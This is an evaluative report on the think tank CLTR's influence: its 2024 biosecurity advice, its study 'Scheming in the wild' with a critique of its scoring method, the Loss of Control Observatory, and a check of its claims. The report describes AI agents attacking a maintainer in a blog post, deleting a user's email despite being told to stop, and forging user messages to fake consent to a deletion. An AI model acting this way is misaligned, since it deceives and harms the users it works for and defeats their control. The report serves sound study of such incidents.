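CLTR's advice from March 2024 is easier to identify because its recommendations are public. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues discussed specialised AI tools trained on biological data. They argued that these tools would probably need different safeguards from those for general chatbots.

It made three recommendations. The AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body (now the AI Security Institute), should regularly review the scientific literature and consult experts to assess the risks. The institute and the national research funder should pay for work on technical safeguards, such as tools that refuse to produce harmful sequences. The science department should write guidelines for developers and ask them to commit voluntarily. Smith and colleagues did not yet propose regulation, because they thought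 nobody understood the risks well enough to decide what regulation should cover.

The government's later work only partly overlaps with this. By 2025 it had a standing capability to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse. CLTR, however, had said evaluations were not currently a practical way to assess specialised tools, and had recommended literature reviews and expert advice instead. The institute's planned second report on AI trends also concerns frontier models, the most capable general systems.

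In July 2026 the UK Government said it would scope options for legislation, including on "dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities". This is closer to CLTR's subject, but goes further than the voluntary guidelines CLTR had asked for. It may have followed from officials understanding the risks better, or it may have nothing to do with CLTR. The government credited no outside group in the passage. On this evidence, the March 2024 paper gave clear and sensible advice but had no demonstrated effect, and CLTR may well have finished it before the ECF decided to make the grant.

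### Scheming in the wild

The best example of work that clearly came after the grant is a study of AI systems that deceive or disobey their users. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that an AI system works towards something its developers or users don't want and hides it. Most earlier evidence came from laboratory tests, where a model may behave differently because it detects the test or because the researchers have in effect prompted it to misbehave. CLTR's researchers looked for cases in ordinary use by collecting posts about them on X (formerly Twitter).

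They searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, this produced 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed the obviously irrelevant ones and left 183,420. These are better understood as posts that passed a deliberately loose filter than as "transcripts", the abstract's term for them.

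A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post and its images from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and a scheming-related explanation had to be more plausible than an innocent one. The researchers told the model to choose the lower score when in doubt. Only 895 posts scored 5 or higher, and the researchers merged reports of the same event to get 698 incidents.

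Not all 698 incidents are cases of scheming, because the count includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only disobedient or only secretive. Most of the incidents (516) scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about the source. Only 30 scored 7 or more.

The only incident that scored 8 involved an AI agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package. When the volunteer who maintained it rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. In a more typical case, an agent with access to someone's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop.

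#### How far to trust the count

The researchers checked Claude's scoring on 52 posts that two experts had scored. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect, the two experts reached 0.70 with each other and Claude reached 0.77 with their consensus. This is encouraging, but the comparison favours Claude a little, because averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual errors. The researchers had also picked Claude as the best of nine models on those same 52 posts.

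A bigger problem is that real examples are rare. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include plenty of them, whereas only about one post in 200 in the full collection scored 5 or more. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 500, that would produce over 360 false reports, about 40% of the 895. A test on 52 posts is far too small to rule out an error rate that low. Checking a random sample of the 895 by hand would give a much better idea of how many are genuine.

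The study's most striking result is the rise in incidents over time. The researchers counted 65 in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the loose filter rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI doesn't fully explain the increase.

The increase could still have several causes. Companies released a string of more capable agents during those five months, and more people were giving agents access to their files and accounts. An AI system with more opportunities to disobey will disobey more often even if its tendencies stay the same. People may also have become better at documenting what went wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge all this, and note that they can't calculate a rate because they don't know how many interactions passed without incident.

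The count depends on what users choose to post. People on X are more likely than most to work in technology, so the study probably catches many failures by coding agents and few in hospitals or schools. Many users won't report what they saw, and some can't because their work is confidential, so the researchers think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher. But screenshots can be fake, and a model that deletes the wrong folder may simply have misunderstood its instructions. The researchers accept that the more severe harms they found, such as the loss of a database with two and a half years of student work, may be better explained by incompetence than by scheming.

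#### The Loss of Control Observatory

CLTR has turned the method into a continuing project, the Loss of Control Observatory, which began in February 2026. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) that CLTR published new figures on 28 August. The observatory recorded 306 incidents in July, nearly double June's 158, and had identified 1,664 by 9 August. The headline places that total in 2026, but the article gives no starting date for the count, so the total may include some or all of the study's 698 incidents.

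In some of the new cases, agents forged messages from the user to make it look as if the user had agreed to something. One agent imitated the user's writing style to fake an order to delete a folder of source code. CLTR said most of the incidents had not caused major harm.

These figures make the 4.9-fold rise look less like a steady trend. June's daily average was about half the March peak of 10.5, and July's total was slightly below the 319 incidents in the study's last month. The 30 days to 7 August narrowly set a record, at 11.3 incidents a day. If the method stayed the same, reported incidents fell by half in the spring and then recovered, while AI agents kept getting more capable. The count is probably more useful for spotting sudden changes and finding cases to investigate than for measuring how dangerous AI is becoming.

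#### Who paid for it

The UK's AI Security Institute funded both the prototype observatory and the writing of the study, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues' acknowledgements, so this work can't simply be credited to the ECF. If the 2024 grant was unrestricted, it may have helped CLTR keep or hire people who later won the institute's funding. CLTR's chief of staff and one of its biosecurity researchers also commented on the draft, and general funds may have covered their time. But the ECF's $150,000 would have paid for only about four weeks of CLTR's estimated costs, so its contribution to a project in 2026 was small at most.

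The institute's funding for the study also makes CLTR's influence harder to judge. It suggests that someone in government thought the work useful, which is a good sign for a think tank meant to help officials. But the money came before the results, so the study did not create that interest. The researchers recommend that safety institutes, AI developers and others invest more in this kind of monitoring. If a government started a new monitoring programme and cited CLTR's method, that would be much better evidence of influence.

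### What CLTR claims

CLTR lists annual reports for 2021 and 2022, but searches found none for 2024 or later. The 2024 report would be the obvious place to look for the influence CLTR claims. Its update for March to May 2024 describes what its staff did. The table compares the main claims in that update, and the later one about funding, with official sources.

| CLTR's claim | Official confirmation |
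|---|---|
| Gave oral evidence to the Lords inquiry on engineering biology | Yes, in the parliamentary transcript |
| Advised the science department on regulating frontier AI | None found |
| Wrote a brief for the department on how AI developers should manage risk | None found |
| Sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft risk assessments | None found |
| Commented on the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI | None found |
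| Received AI Security Institute funding for the observatory | None found |

There is no particular reason to doubt the unconfirmed claims, since CLTR named the departments concerned and they could easily have contradicted it. But the claims are about CLTR's activity. Even the officially confirmed one shows only that Rose spoke to a committee of peers, not that a minister acted as a result.

The brief on AI developers may be the easiest piece of CLTR's private work to follow up. CLTR said in 2024 that it was finishing its edits and would publish the brief soon. A reader with the published text could compare its recommendations with any rules the department later proposed, and check whether the department cited the brief.
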